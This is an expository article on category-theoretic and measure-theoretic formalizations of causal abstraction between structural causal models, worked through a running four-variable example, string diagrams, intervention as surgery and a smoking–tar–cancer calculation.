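# Category-theoretic and measure-theoretic formalizations of causal abstraction

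## Causal models, interventions and abstraction by a map between values

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal model and a coarse causal model of the same system. A causal model describes which variables influence which others, and what happens to the rest when an intervention fixes some of them. The coarse model abstracts the detailed one when intervening and then coarsening gives the same result as coarsening and then intervening. Heating a gas is the standard example. A physicist can change the motion of about 10²² molecules per litre and then work out the temperature and pressure, or can reason about temperature and pressure directly. The two answers must agree for the coarse model to be an abstraction of the detailed one.

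Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) gave the first formal definition of causal abstraction in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. They wanted to know when, for example, a model of averaged brain activity is consistent with a model of single neurons. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) list three later uses of the idea: answering causal questions at a different level from that of the data, explaining neural networks by simpler models, and learning causal variables from raw data.

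Later writers have recast causal abstraction in category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they compose, and in measure theory, the mathematics of probability over arbitrary sets. Their proposals generalise or repair a few definitions from 2017 and 2018, so those definitions come first here. Each is based on a function τ that maps detailed values to coarse ones.

### Causal models and interventions

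A *structural causal model* (SCM) consists of variables, one function per variable, and a distribution over noise. Each variable X takes its value from its parents (the variables that influence it directly) and a noise term:

$$X = f_X(\mathrm{pa}(X),\, U_X).$$

One full setting u of the noise terms is a *context*. If no variable influences itself through a loop, the equations have exactly one solution M(u) in each context, so all the randomness in the model comes from the noise:

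$$\Pr(v) = \Pr(\{u : M(u) = v\}).$$

A *do-intervention* do(S=s) replaces the functions for the variables in S by the constants s and leaves every other function alone. Solving the altered equations context by context gives a new distribution:

$$\Pr{}^{\mathrm{do}(S=s)}(v) = \Pr(\{u : M(u, \mathrm{do}(S=s)) = v\}).$$

An SCM thus yields a family of distributions, one per intervention. Rubenstein and colleagues also attach to each model a list of *allowed* interventions, which affects whether one model counts as an abstraction of another. In their example of a room with two light bulbs and no access to the switch, a person can take a bulb out but cannot turn it on, so only removing a bulb is on the list.

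A *causal Bayesian network* (CBN) leaves out the noise terms and keeps only conditional probabilities. It has a directed acyclic graph (arrows between variables, no loops) and, for each variable, a distribution given its parents. The joint distribution is the product

$$P(v) = \prod_{X} P(x \mid \mathrm{pa}(x)),$$

and do(S=s) deletes the factors that belong to S:

$$P(v \mid \mathrm{do}(S=s)) = \prod_{X \notin S} P(x \mid \mathrm{pa}(x)) \ \text{ if } v \text{ agrees with } s, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

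The word *mechanism* refers to both the function in an SCM and the conditional distribution in a CBN. Many SCMs share one CBN because different arrangements of the noise can produce the same conditional probabilities.

Each mechanism in a CBN is a *Markov kernel*: a map that assigns to every input a probability distribution over outputs. On finite sets a kernel k from X to Y is a table of numbers with

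$$k(y \mid x) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{y} k(y \mid x) = 1 \ \text{ for every } x,$$

and two kernels in a row compose by matrix multiplication:

$$(g \circ f)(z \mid x) = \sum_{y} g(z \mid y)\, f(y \mid x).$$

An ordinary function is the special case in which every entry is 0 or 1. A mechanism is usually written as P(X | pa(X)), but Lorenz and Tull point out that it need not arise by conditioning a joint distribution. It is defined for every setting of the parents, including settings that never occur without intervention but that an intervention may well produce.

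Finally, a function τ from low-level states to high-level states carries distributions along with it. The *pushforward* of P under τ gives each high-level state the total probability of the low-level states that τ sends there:

$$\tau(P)(h) = P(\{l : \tau(l) = h\}).$$

### A running example

The low-level model has four binary variables. A is a fair coin. Given A, the variables B₁ and B₂ are independent, and each equals 1 with probability 0.2 if A=0 and 0.7 if A=1. C depends on B₁ and B₂. As an SCM, with U_A a fair coin and the other noise terms independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the equations are

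$$A = U_A, \qquad B_i = 1 \text{ if } U_i \le 0.2 + 0.5A, \text{ else } 0, \qquad C = 1 \text{ if } U_C \le g(B_1,B_2), \text{ else } 0.$$

The high-level model is a chain A→B→C, where B stands for the sum B₁+B₂ and takes the values 0, 1 and 2. The abstraction map is τ(a, b₁, b₂, c) = (a, b₁+b₂, c).

For A=0, the four settings (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) of the pair have probabilities 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. For A=1 they have probabilities 0.09, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.49. Pushing both lines forward along the sum gives the high-level mechanism for B:

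$$P(B \mid A=0) = (0.64,\ 0.32,\ 0.04), \qquad P(B \mid A=1) = (0.09,\ 0.42,\ 0.49).$$

There are two versions of the low-level model, which differ only in the probability g that C=1.

| Setting of (B₁, B₂) | B | P(C=1), version 1 | P(C=1), version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Someone who observes only A, B and C cannot tell the versions apart. For either value of A, the settings (0,1) and (1,0) are equally likely, so in version 2 the 0.3 and the 0.7 average to 0.5. In both versions P(C=1) is 0.64·0.1 + 0.32·0.5 + 0.04·0.9 = 0.26 when A=0, and the same calculation with the weights for A=1 gives 0.66. Setting A by hand does not distinguish them either, because nothing influences A.

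B can be set to 1 in two ways, (0,1) and (1,0). In version 1, both give P(C=1) = 0.5. In version 2, (0,1) gives 0.3 and (1,0) gives 0.7, so the effect of do(B=1) on C has no single value.

Medicine has long had this problem. Rubenstein and colleagues describe trials that raised or lowered patients' total cholesterol through diet and led to opposite conclusions about heart disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the disease, and two diets could raise the total by the same amount, one by raising LDL and the other by raising HDL.

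### Exact transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues turn the comparison into a definition with two maps. The abstraction map τ sends low-level states to high-level states. The intervention map ω sends each allowed low-level intervention to an allowed high-level one. The high-level model is an *exact transformation* of the low-level model if, for every allowed low-level intervention i,

$$\Pr{}_H^{\omega(i)} = \tau\big(\Pr{}_L^{\,i}\big).$$

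The right-hand side intervenes below and then coarsens. The left-hand side translates the intervention and carries it out above.

They put two conditions on ω. It must be surjective, so that every high-level intervention has at least one low-level counterpart and, if people can perform the low-level interventions, they can also perform the high-level ones. It must also preserve order, where one intervention comes before another if the second fixes everything the first fixes, at the same values, and perhaps more. Their example for the second condition has X₁ constantly equal to 1 and a high-level variable Y₁ = X₁+X₂. Setting X₂ to 0 makes Y₁ equal to 1, and then setting X₁ to 0 as well makes Y₁ equal to 0. At the low level, the second intervention adds to the first. At the high level, do(Y₁=0) contradicts do(Y₁=1), so someone reasoning from the high-level model would conclude that the first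 intervention had to be undone.

Version 1 of the running example meets the definition if the allowed low-level interventions set A, or C, or B₁ and B₂ together, or any combination of these, and ω replaces the pair by its sum. The allowed set cannot include an intervention on B₁ alone. Under do(B₁=1), B equals 2 with probability 0.45 and 1 otherwise, and no do-intervention on the chain A→B→C produces that distribution.

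With the same list, version 2 fails whatever high-level mechanism is chosen for C. The interventions do(B₁=0, B₂=1) and do(B₁=1, B₂=0) both fix B at 1 and leave A and C random, so ω can only map them to do(B=1). P(C=1) would then have to be both 0.3 and 0.7 under do(B=1). If the list contains only "do nothing" and do(A=a), version 2 passes with the same high-level model as version 1. Exactness therefore depends on the list, as Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge when they note that their own examples would stop being exact if the modeller allowed more interventions.

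Their theorem on averages has the same structure as version 1. Suppose n real-valued variables W_j influence m variables Z_i linearly, with Z_i = Σ_j a_ij W_j + noise. If every column of the coefficient matrix has the same sum a, then each W_j has the same effect on the total of the Z's. The average of the Z's then depends on the W's only through their average, with coefficient an/m, and the model of the two averages is an exact transformation of the full model. Each allowed intervention must set all the W's, all the Z's, or both. The other two families are models that leave out variables that nobody intervenes on or that have no effects, and models of the resting state of a process that evolves in time.

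### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

The definition is too permissive, though, because two models with nothing in common can be exact transformations of each other. In an example from *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018), each model allows only the empty intervention and has all its probability on a single context, so it produces only one state. The definition is then satisfied in either direction by a map τ that sends every state of one model to the one state the other produces.

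*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) points out that rearranging the values of τ among states of equal probability keeps the transformation exact, even if the rearrangement has no causal meaning. In Version 1, for example, the high-level states (A,B,C) = (0,1,0) and (0,1,1) both have probability 0.08. A map τ′ that flips C when A=0 and B=1, and otherwise equals τ, therefore produces the same distribution as τ. The distributions also match under every allowed intervention on A and on the pair B₁, B₂. Only an intervention that sets C distinguishes the two maps.

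Beckers and Halpern respond with a sequence of stricter definitions.

**Uniform transformation.** Here they drop the fixed distribution. For the same τ and ω, *every* distribution over low-level noise must have some distribution over high-level noise that makes the transformation exact. Equivalently, there is a map τ_U from low-level contexts to high-level contexts with

$$\tau\big(M_L(u,\, i)\big) = M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\, \omega(i)\big)$$

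for every context u and every allowed intervention i. This rules out agreement that depends on a lucky choice of probabilities, such as that between the two unrelated models. It also rules out τ′: in the context U₁=0.1, U₂=0.9, U_C=0.3, both B and C equal 1 whatever A is, yet τ′ reports C=0 under do(A=0) and C=1 under do(A=1), which is impossible in a chain where A acts on C only through B.

**τ-abstraction.** The next definition derives ω from τ, so ω can no longer be chosen separately. The derived map ω_τ sends do(S=s) to do(T=t) if applying τ to all the low-level states that agree with S=s gives exactly the set of high-level states that agree with T=t. If no setting T=t meets this condition, ω_τ is undefined at do(S=s). In the running example, ω_τ sends do(B₁=0, B₂=1) to do(B=1) and is undefined at do(B₁=1), because that intervention leaves B free to be 1 or 2 but not 0. Beckers and Halpern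 call the high-level model a τ-abstraction if τ is surjective, some surjective τ_U satisfies the equation above, and the allowed high-level interventions are exactly those that ω_τ yields from the allowed low-level ones.

This rules out a mismatched ω. Otherwise, a model where X₂ copies X₁ and a model where the two are independent can be uniform transformations of each other, with τ as the identity and ω matching do(X₁=x) in the first model with do(X₁=x, X₂=x) in the second. It also rules out a high-level model that is richer than the low-level one, such as one with an extra switch that τ always sets to "on" but that would change every other mechanism if it were off.

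**Strong τ-abstraction.** The modeller can still choose which interventions to allow. Strong τ-abstraction removes this choice by requiring every high-level intervention and every low-level intervention on which ω_τ is defined. The modeller therefore cannot justify a bad high-level variable by omitting problematic interventions, or use high-level variables that cannot be set one at a time.

Beckers and Halpern see value in some of the cases that fail here. One describes a falling object by its velocity v, height h and mass m, and maps these to kinetic and potential energy, (½mv², 9.81mh). Fixing the mass still leaves every pair of energies reachable by some v and h, so ω_τ sends do(M=m) to the empty intervention, even though changing the mass changes the energies. If interventions that set only the mass are excluded, the two energies form a sensible τ-abstraction. Another case is a grid of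 100×100 black or white pixels, with one high-level variable counting the black pixels in the upper half and another counting those in the left half. The two halves share 2,500 pixels, so the counts can't differ by more than 2,500, and no low-level intervention sets one count while leaving the other entirely free.

**Constructive abstraction.** The last definition restricts the form of τ. The low-level variables must fall into disjoint clusters, one for each high-level variable, with perhaps a leftover cluster that the high level ignores. The map τ must consist of separate maps, each computing one high-level variable from its cluster. This rules out a τ that uses one low-level variable to compute two high-level ones, as mass is used to compute both energies. It is less clear how many strong abstractions the condition excludes, because Beckers and Halpern conjectured, but did not prove, that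 every strong abstraction is constructive under minor technical conditions.

They expect constructive abstraction to be the most common notion in practice, and all three of the Rubenstein group's applications satisfy it. Version 1 also satisfies it, with the clusters {A}, {B₁, B₂} and {C}. Version 2 is not even a strong abstraction, whatever equations one writes for the high-level model. Whenever U_C lies between 0.3 and 0.7, which happens with probability 0.4, C is 0 under do(B₁=0, B₂=1) and 1 under do(B₁=1, B₂=0), but ω_τ maps both interventions to do(B=1).

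The verdict on version 1 also depends on how the high-level model represents noise. It holds if the high-level equation for B keeps both noise terms U₁ and U₂. Suppose instead that a single uniform number determines B given A. For A=0, B is 0 up to 0.64, 1 up to 0.96 and 2 above that; for A=1, the cut-offs are 0.09 and 0.51. The conditional probabilities are the same, so the high-level CBN is the same and the transformation is still exact, but it is no longer uniform. In the context U₁=0.1, U₂=0.9, B equals 1 for either value of A. To reproduce this, the single number would have to lie both between 0.64 and 0.96 and between 0.09 and 0.51, which is impossible. Exactness depends only on distributions under interventions, whereas the definitions from the uniform transformation onwards depend on details of an SCM that a CBN does not contain. This difference matters when assessing whether a later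 formalism built on CBNs recovers the older notions.

### What the τ-definitions leave partly open

Zennaro's *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022) reviews earlier definitions and sorts them by the properties they require. For example, τ-abstraction requires τ to be surjective, but exact transformation does not, so an exact transformation may have high-level outcomes to which no low-level outcome maps. The paper also lists properties that everyone had taken for granted.

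One is determinism, meaning that each low-level state has exactly one high-level state and each low-level intervention has at most one high-level counterpart. Zennaro suggests that a stochastic map, a kernel in place of τ, could express uncertainty about how the levels correspond, and that such a map might even run from high-level outcomes to low-level ones. Version 2 shows why this could be useful. If whoever carries out do(B=1) picks (0,1) or (1,0) by a fair coin toss, P(C=1) is 0.5 and the high-level model is right again, but ω cannot represent the coin toss.

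Continuous and infinite systems are a second difficulty, though the τ-definitions do not exclude them. Rubenstein and colleagues work with real-valued variables, with loops where the equations still have a unique solution, and with a process that has one variable for every integer time. But Beckers and Halpern's formulas use the probabilities of single states, which are usually zero in a continuous model. When they derive the context map τ_U from a uniform transformation, they also assume countably many allowed low-level interventions, whereas do(X=x) for real x already gives uncountably many. Zennaro restricts his comparison to finitely many variables with finitely many values each. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) goes further and takes probabilities and the kernels that describe interventions as its primitive objects, instead of equations. One map between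 the levels then also determines how those kernels transform, so there is no separate ω to find.

Composing exact transformations gives another exact transformation, and the same holds for uniform ones, but real models are rarely exact. A high-level model that predicts 0.5 for do(B=1) in version 2 is off by 0.2 whichever way someone sets the pair, and it may still be good enough. Rubenstein and colleagues left such a "softening" of their condition to future work, and *Approximate Causal Abstractions* extended the exact account to high-level models that only approximate the system. A definition for one pair of models does not settle what happens to the error over several inexact steps.

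The fourth gap is between a model's graph and its values and probabilities. Zennaro distinguishes a structural layer, where an abstraction relates the nodes and arrows of two graphs, from a distributional layer, where it relates values and probabilities. The definitions of Rubenstein and colleagues and of Beckers and Halpern belong to the distributional layer. They constrain the graphs only indirectly, by requiring distributions to match, and this constraint can be very weak when few interventions are allowed. *Neural Causal Abstractions* gives an example of two high-level models, one with a causal link that the other lacks, that are both exact transformations of the same low-level model under the same τ. Even constructive abstraction assigns clusters to variables without any explicit condition on arrows. Lorenz and Tull attribute the problem partly to the notion of an intervention itself.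 The intervention do(B=1) combines a change to the graph, which removes B's dependence on A, with a choice of value, 1. The change to the graph is the same for every value of B and can be specified before any probabilities are chosen.

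## Causal models as string diagrams

String diagrams let one write down a causal model, and change it, before choosing any probabilities, so they can describe the graph part of an intervention on its own. They show processes as boxes and variables as the wires between them, and each diagram stands for an exact expression in a certain kind of category. Lorenz and Tull (2023), in *Causal models in string diagrams*, credit Fong's 2013 master's thesis with the construction that turns a graph into such a diagram. Fritz's *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels* (2020) supplies much of the probability theory behind it.

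### Processes, copying and discarding

A *category* consists of objects and morphisms between them. A morphism f: X→Y is a process that takes an X and returns a Y. It composes with a morphism g: Y→Z to give g∘f: X→Z. Composition is associative, and every object has an identity morphism that does nothing.

The main example here is FStoch. Its objects are finite sets and its morphisms are the Markov kernels of the previous section, written as stochastic matrices with one column per input and one row per output.

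A *monoidal* category can also put processes side by side. Two objects have a product X⊗Y, and two processes have a product f⊗g that runs both at once. In FStoch, X⊗Y is the set of pairs (x, y), and the probabilities multiply:

$$(f \otimes g)(x', y' \mid x, y) = f(x' \mid x)\, g(y' \mid y).$$

There is also a unit object I, which in FStoch is a set with one element. A process from I to X is a matrix with a single column, so it is a probability distribution on X. Category theorists call it a *state*.

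String diagrams are read here from bottom to top. Stacking one box on another means composition, and placing boxes side by side means ⊗. The unit I is drawn as blank space. All monoidal categories used here are *symmetric*, which means that wires may also cross. Sliding a box along its wire doesn't change the process the diagram represents, so several algebraic laws don't need to be stated separately.

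Probability needs two more pieces. *Copy* sends x to the pair (x, x), and *discard* is the process from X to I that throws x away, in FStoch a single row of 1s. Copying a value and discarding one of the copies amounts to doing nothing, and it doesn't matter which copy is which. Lorenz and Tull call a symmetric monoidal category with these pieces a *cd-category*. It is a *Markov category* if, in addition, running any process and discarding its whole output is the same as discarding its input:

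$$\mathrm{discard}_Y \circ f = \mathrm{discard}_X.$$

For matrices of non-negative numbers, this equation holds exactly when every column sums to 1. FStoch is therefore a Markov category, while the larger category of all non-negative matrices is only a cd-category.

The equation allows one to erase a box from a diagram when none of its outputs are used. *Markov categories, causal theories, and the do-calculus* (2022) uses this rule to prove that discarding one variable from an intervention's joint effect on two variables leaves the intervention's effect on the other.

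Copying also gives a definition of determinism that never mentions functions. A process f is *deterministic* if

$$\mathrm{copy}_Y \circ f = (f \otimes f) \circ \mathrm{copy}_X.$$

The left side runs f once and copies the result, while the right side copies the input and runs f twice, independently. If f returns y with probability p on some input, the left side gives the pair (y, y) probability p and the right side gives it p². These agree only if p is 0 or 1, so the deterministic morphisms of FStoch are the ordinary functions. The mechanism of B₁ in the running example is not deterministic. For A=0, running it once and copying gives the pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) probabilities 0.8, 0, 0 and 0.2, while running it twice gives 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The map that adds B₁ and B₂ is deterministic, as is any other function τ between levels.

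None of this requires finite sets. The category Stoch has as its objects all *measurable spaces*, meaning sets with a specified family of subsets that can have probabilities. Its morphisms are Markov kernels between them, and an integral takes the place of the sum:

$$(g \circ f)(E \mid x) = \int_Y g(E \mid y)\, f(dy \mid x).$$

*The d-separation criterion in Categorical Probability* (Fritz and Klingler, 2022) lists several more Markov categories. BorelStoch restricts Stoch to standard Borel spaces, which are well-behaved and include the real line. Gauss contains linear maps with added Gaussian noise. Another category has no probabilities, and its matrix entries are 1 if an outcome is possible and 0 if it is not. A proof that uses only the diagram laws holds in all of these categories.

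### From a graph to a functor

A directed acyclic graph generates a *free* Markov category. The graph of the low-level model in the running example supplies four boxes:

$$a: I \to A, \qquad b_1: A \to B_1, \qquad b_2: A \to B_2, \qquad c: B_1 \otimes B_2 \to C.$$

The morphisms of the free category are all the diagrams one can wire together from these boxes, copies and discards. Two diagrams are the same morphism if the laws above turn one into the other. At this stage, A, B₁ and the rest are only labels, with no sets or numbers assigned to them.

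In the diagram of the whole model, box a sits at the bottom and has no input. Its output wire A splits into three strands, which go to the top edge of the diagram, into b₁ and into b₂. The wires B₁ and B₂, which leave b₁ and b₂, each split in two, with one strand going to the top edge and the other into c. The output of c goes straight to the top edge. The diagram thus has no inputs and four outputs, with one box for each variable and one strand into a box for each arrow of the graph. If nobody observes B₂, one removes only its strand to the top edge.

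A *functor* assigns the numbers to a diagram. It is a map F between categories that preserves identities and composition, so that F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f). The functors used here also preserve ⊗, copy and discard, so once F has assigned a finite set to each wire and a stochastic matrix to each box, its value on every larger diagram is determined. Such a functor from the free category of a graph to FStoch is therefore a causal Bayesian network on that graph. Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi (2018), in *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery*, prove that the correspondence is one to one. Their free category also contains a uniform distribution for every wire, which they need for interventions.

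Versions 1 and 2 of the running example are functors on the same free category. They agree on a, b₁ and b₂ but differ on c. The high-level chain A→B→C generates a different free category, with three boxes. A natural transformation (a family of maps from one functor to another) requires both functors to have the same source category, so it cannot directly relate the high-level model to either version.

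As an example of a composite, take the part of the diagram that leads from A to C, with version 2's matrices. Copying A and then running b₁ and b₂ side by side gives a matrix with four rows, for the pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Multiplying it by the matrix for c gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.7 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.7 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & 0.09 \\ 0.16 & 0.21 \\ 0.16 & 0.21 \\ 0.04 & 0.49 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.74 & 0.34 \\ 0.26 & 0.66 \end{pmatrix}.$$

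The bottom row holds the probabilities that C=1 when A=0 and when A=1. Putting the fair coin a underneath averages the two columns, so P(C=1) = 0.46.

Lorenz and Tull also draw structural causal models as string diagrams. Each mechanism is a deterministic box with an extra input for a noise state, and every stochastic matrix can be decomposed this way. The noise can hide a parent's influence on its child. For example, if X is 1 exactly when Y and a fair coin differ, the function depends on Y, but in the resulting matrix X is 0 or 1 with probability 0.5 each, whatever Y is. Lorenz and Tull therefore allow causal models in which a parent has no visible effect on the matrix.

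They also use determinism to explain why a causal mechanism should have only one output. A deterministic box with outputs B and C always splits into one box for B and another for C, each with its own copy of the input. A random box may not split this way. For example, a process that tosses one coin and reports the result on two wires can't be replaced by two boxes that each toss a separate coin. The explanation therefore works for someone who thinks all randomness comes from unknown noise, but not for someone who takes kernels as basic.

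### Intervention as surgery

An intervention on a variable removes the box that produces it. The box's input wires now end in discards. Its output wire can either stay open as an input of the diagram, which gives the *abstract* do-intervention, or receive a fixed value, which gives the *concrete* one.

In the running example, cutting out boxes b₁ and b₂ leaves wire A running straight to the top. The open wires B₁ and B₂ enter from below, and each splits into a strand to the top and a strand into c. The result is a process from B₁⊗B₂ to all four variables. If we want just C, discarding the other outputs erases box a and leaves only c. The first matrix in the product above therefore contains the distributions of C under all four interventions do(B₁=b₁, B₂=b₂), and plugging in a fixed pair of values selects the column for that intervention.

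The plugged-in state need not be a fixed value. It can put probability ½ on (0,1) and ½ on (1,0), which is the coin toss that the intervention map ω could not express. But the diagram does not yet connect this state to do(B=1) in the high-level model.

Cutting a box differs from conditioning on its output. In version 2, under do(B₁=1), the probability that B₂=1 stays at 0.45, and P(C=1) is 0.55·0.7 + 0.45·0.9 = 0.79. *Observing* B₁=1 makes A=1 more likely, which raises the probability that B₂=1 to about 0.59 and P(C=1) to about 0.82. The results differ because b₁ and b₂ share a wire from A in the diagram before the cut.

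Jacobs and colleagues express surgery as a functor, cut_X, from the free category to itself. It replaces the box x with one that discards its inputs and outputs the uniform distribution, and leaves every wire and every other box unchanged. The functor changes only the syntax, which the original model F then interprets, so F∘cut_X is the model after the intervention. The uniform distribution represents a randomised trial, and conditioning on X then gives the effect of each value.

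Lorenz and Tull allow a much broader class of interventions, which may replace any set of mechanisms with any others on the same variables, as long as no loops appear. For example, a new b₂ could take both A and B₁ as inputs, which would add an arrow to the graph. They also define *open causal models*, which are causal models with inputs, such as the diagram with b₁ and b₂ cut out. Open models compose like processes, so a model from A to the pair B₁, B₂ and a model from that pair to C combine into a model from A to C. Open models form their own symmetric monoidal category, so one can build a large causal model from parts and intervene on a part.

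### Working out an effect without intervening

Causal inference often has to predict an intervention that nobody can carry out. Jacobs and colleagues take up a textbook case from Judea Pearl, whose work founded much of the field. A scientist has data on smoking (S) and cancer (C), and wants to know whether smoking causes cancer. A tobacco company replies that some hidden factor H, such as a genetic condition, may lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Data on S and C alone cannot settle the dispute. The scientist then measures tar in the lungs (T) as well, and finds these joint probabilities:

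| | C=0 | C=1 |
|---|---|---|
| S=0, T=0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| S=0, T=1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| S=1, T=0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| S=1, T=1 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Cancer occurs in 0.12/0.63 = 19% of non-smokers and 0.25/0.37 = 68% of smokers. How much of this gap would survive a randomised trial?

The assumed diagram has a box for H, a box s from H to S, a box t from S to T, and a box c from T and H to C. The argument depends on two missing wires, from H to t and from S to c, which allow t to be removed from the diagram whole. Removing t leaves a process with a hole in it, called a *comb*, which outputs S, then takes a value of T as input, and then outputs C. The value of T can affect C but not S, because S is output before T is supplied.

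Jacobs and colleagues prove that if every combination of values has positive probability, a joint distribution on three variables splits in exactly one way into a comb and a process that fills the hole. Here the filler is P(T | S), and the comb is

$$f(s, c \mid t) = P(s)\, P(c \mid s, t).$$

Both come from the table, even though H does not appear there. Since the split is unique, they must also be the pieces of the assumed diagram.

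Adding up the comb's values over S gives the probability of cancer when someone sets T by hand. Without tar it is 0.63·(0.10/0.60) + 0.37·(0.05/0.15) = 0.228. With tar it is 0.63·(0.02/0.03) + 0.37·(0.20/0.22) = 0.756. Tar is present in 4.8% of non-smokers and 59.5% of smokers. Now reassemble the pieces, but cut the connection between the S that the comb emits and the S that enters t, and set the second one freely:

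$$P(C{=}1 \mid \mathrm{do}(S{=}0)) = 0.952 \cdot 0.228 + 0.048 \cdot 0.756 \approx 0.25,$$

$$P(C{=}1 \mid \mathrm{do}(S{=}1)) = 0.405 \cdot 0.228 + 0.595 \cdot 0.756 \approx 0.54.$$

So smoking roughly doubles the risk in this invented population, compared with a factor of about 3.5 in the raw figures. With other numbers, smoking can have no effect, or even a protective one, despite an equally strong raw correlation. The calculation is valid only if the two missing wires are rightly left out of the diagram. If the hidden factor also affected how much tar stays in the lungs, the calculation would not isolate t.

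Pearl's front-door criterion had already given the answer for this graph. Jacobs and colleagues generalise the argument to an intervention on a single variable X in any graph where all the boxes that use X fit into one piece of the diagram, and no hidden wire connects that piece to the part that produces X. This covers the single-variable front-door and back-door criteria. It also matches a condition of Tian and Pearl but is slightly more general, because they assumed that each hidden variable has no parents and exactly two observed children. Tian and Pearl's condition is also necessary in their setting, whereas Jacobs and colleagues prove only that theirs is sufficient, and only for finite sets.

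Lorenz and Tull address the objection that algorithms for such problems already exist, so a machine could do the work. They reply that good notation helps people who reason through an example by hand, especially students. The diagram does make it easy to see which piece to remove in this example, but this is a matter of convenience. Fritz and Klingler's result is more plausibly new mathematics.

### Reading independence off a diagram

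A graph implies that certain variables are independent once others are known. The usual test is *d-separation*, which checks every path between two variables, applying one rule where arrows meet head to head and another everywhere else. Fritz and Klingler instead check whether parts of a diagram are disconnected. To test whether a set Z separates X from Y, they discard every output other than X, Y and Z, erase the boxes that no longer contribute to any remaining output, and then remove the wires in Z. Z separates X from Y if X and Y are now in disconnected parts of the diagram.

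In the running example, Z = {A} separates B₁ from B₂, because discarding C erases box c and removing the wire A then leaves nothing connecting b₁ and b₂. With Z = {A, C}, box c stays because C is not discarded. Removing the wires A and C still leaves both B₁ and B₂ entering that box, so Z does not separate them. The probabilities in version 2 are consistent with this. When A=0 and C=1, B₂ equals 1 with probability 0.43 if B₁=0 and 0.24 if B₁=1, because each makes the other less necessary as an explanation of C.

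Fritz and Klingler prove that their test agrees with the usual one whenever the diagram comes from a directed acyclic graph. By their main theorem, a process has the form of a given diagram exactly when it satisfies all the independences identified by the test. In the running example, these reduce to B₁ being independent of B₂ given A, and C being independent of A given B₁ and B₂. The theorem assumes that every wire is an output and that no box occurs twice. Diagrams may have inputs and boxes with several outputs, which ordinary graphs do not directly allow.

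The theorem also needs the category to *have conditionals*, which means that any process with two outputs must be equivalent to one that produces the first output and then uses it, along with the input, to produce the second. FStoch, Gauss, BorelStoch and the category of possible and impossible outcomes all have conditionals, so one proof covers finite, Gaussian, general real-valued and possibilistic variables. Stoch, the most general category of kernels, does not have them. In Stoch, the independences still guarantee that a process has the form of the diagram, but Fritz and Klingler's proof of the converse does not work. BorelStoch is therefore the safer choice for continuous models.

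Fritz and Klingler leave open the case where a box occurs more than once. The running example shows why this case is harder. Since b₁ and b₂ have the same matrix, one could treat them as two uses of a single box b, and every functor would then have to give them equal probabilities. This equality can't be tested using independences. If B₂ had probability 0.3 instead of 0.2 of being 1 when A=0, the same independences would hold, but a single box b could not produce both variables. A theorem that covered repeated boxes would therefore need a condition beyond independence.

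### Putting the intervention inside the diagram

Surgery still acts on a diagram from outside. The free category of the running example contains boxes for the four mechanisms but none for "cut out b₁", because the cut is a functor on the whole category. The models before and after the intervention are two separate diagrams, and neither diagram shows how they are related.

An ordinary diagram can imitate an intervention by giving b₁ a second input, a switch with the values "leave alone", 0 and 1, where 0 and 1 override A. But the switch then looks like another cause of B₁, just like A. Sarkis and Zanasi (2025), in *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning*, give such controls a separate kind of wire. In their *graded* categories, a process has inputs, outputs and a grade, which is the type of the parameters it uses besides its inputs. A grading wire carries these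 parameters into the box. Plugging another process into that wire, called *regrading*, changes the parameters before the box receives them and leaves the inputs and outputs as they were.

Sarkis and Zanasi use grading wires in causal models to mark the points where someone may intervene. The observational and interventional models are then regradings of one diagram, and an equation between diagrams can include both. The theorem of Jacobs and colleagues on single-variable interventions also holds in this setting, though its proof needs one extra step to keep track of the grading.

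## Abstraction mechanism by mechanism

To test a constructive abstraction, one compares the distributions that the two models produce under interventions. Let S be a set of high-level variables and π(S) the low-level variables in their clusters. Cut the boxes of π(S) out of the low-level diagram, leave their wires open as inputs, and call the resulting process L_do(π(S)). The high-level process H_do(S) comes about in the same way. Lorenz and Tull show that a constructive abstraction amounts to one equation for every S:

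$$\tau \circ L_{\mathrm{do}(\pi(S))} = H_{\mathrm{do}(S)} \circ \tau.$$

These processes are called *queries* because each is a question put to a model, with inputs and outputs. The equations make τ a natural transformation between the functor that maps high-level queries to their answers and the functor that does the same for their low-level counterparts.

The running example has three high-level variables, so there are eight sets S and eight equations. None of these equations specifies which low-level boxes implement the high-level mechanism P(B | A). A stronger requirement is that each high-level mechanism match a specific part of the low-level diagram, up to τ. Category theorists have tried three ways of stating this requirement.

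### A graph homomorphism from low to high

Otsuka and Saigo (2022), in *On the Equivalence of Causal Models*, start from the graphs. They object that the earlier definitions depend on a chosen list of interventions and do not take the arrows into account. Their approach is based on a *graph homomorphism* φ, which sends each low-level variable to a high-level one so that every arrow X→Y becomes an arrow φ(X)→φ(Y). The homomorphism φ induces a functor Φ from low-level diagrams to high-level diagrams.

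The two models are functors F_L and F_H, and they have different source categories. Composing F_H with Φ removes this obstacle, since F_H∘Φ takes a low-level diagram and fills it in with high-level numbers. The high-level model is a *Φ-abstraction* of the low-level one if there is a natural transformation α from F_L to F_H∘Φ. In other words, every low-level variable X has a stochastic matrix α_X from its values to those of φ(X), and for every box f from X to Y

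$$\alpha_Y \circ F_L(f) = F_H(\Phi(f)) \circ \alpha_X.$$

If every α_X has an inverse that is also a stochastic matrix, the models are *Φ-equivalent*. Only permutation matrices have such an inverse, so equivalent models differ only in how they label their values.

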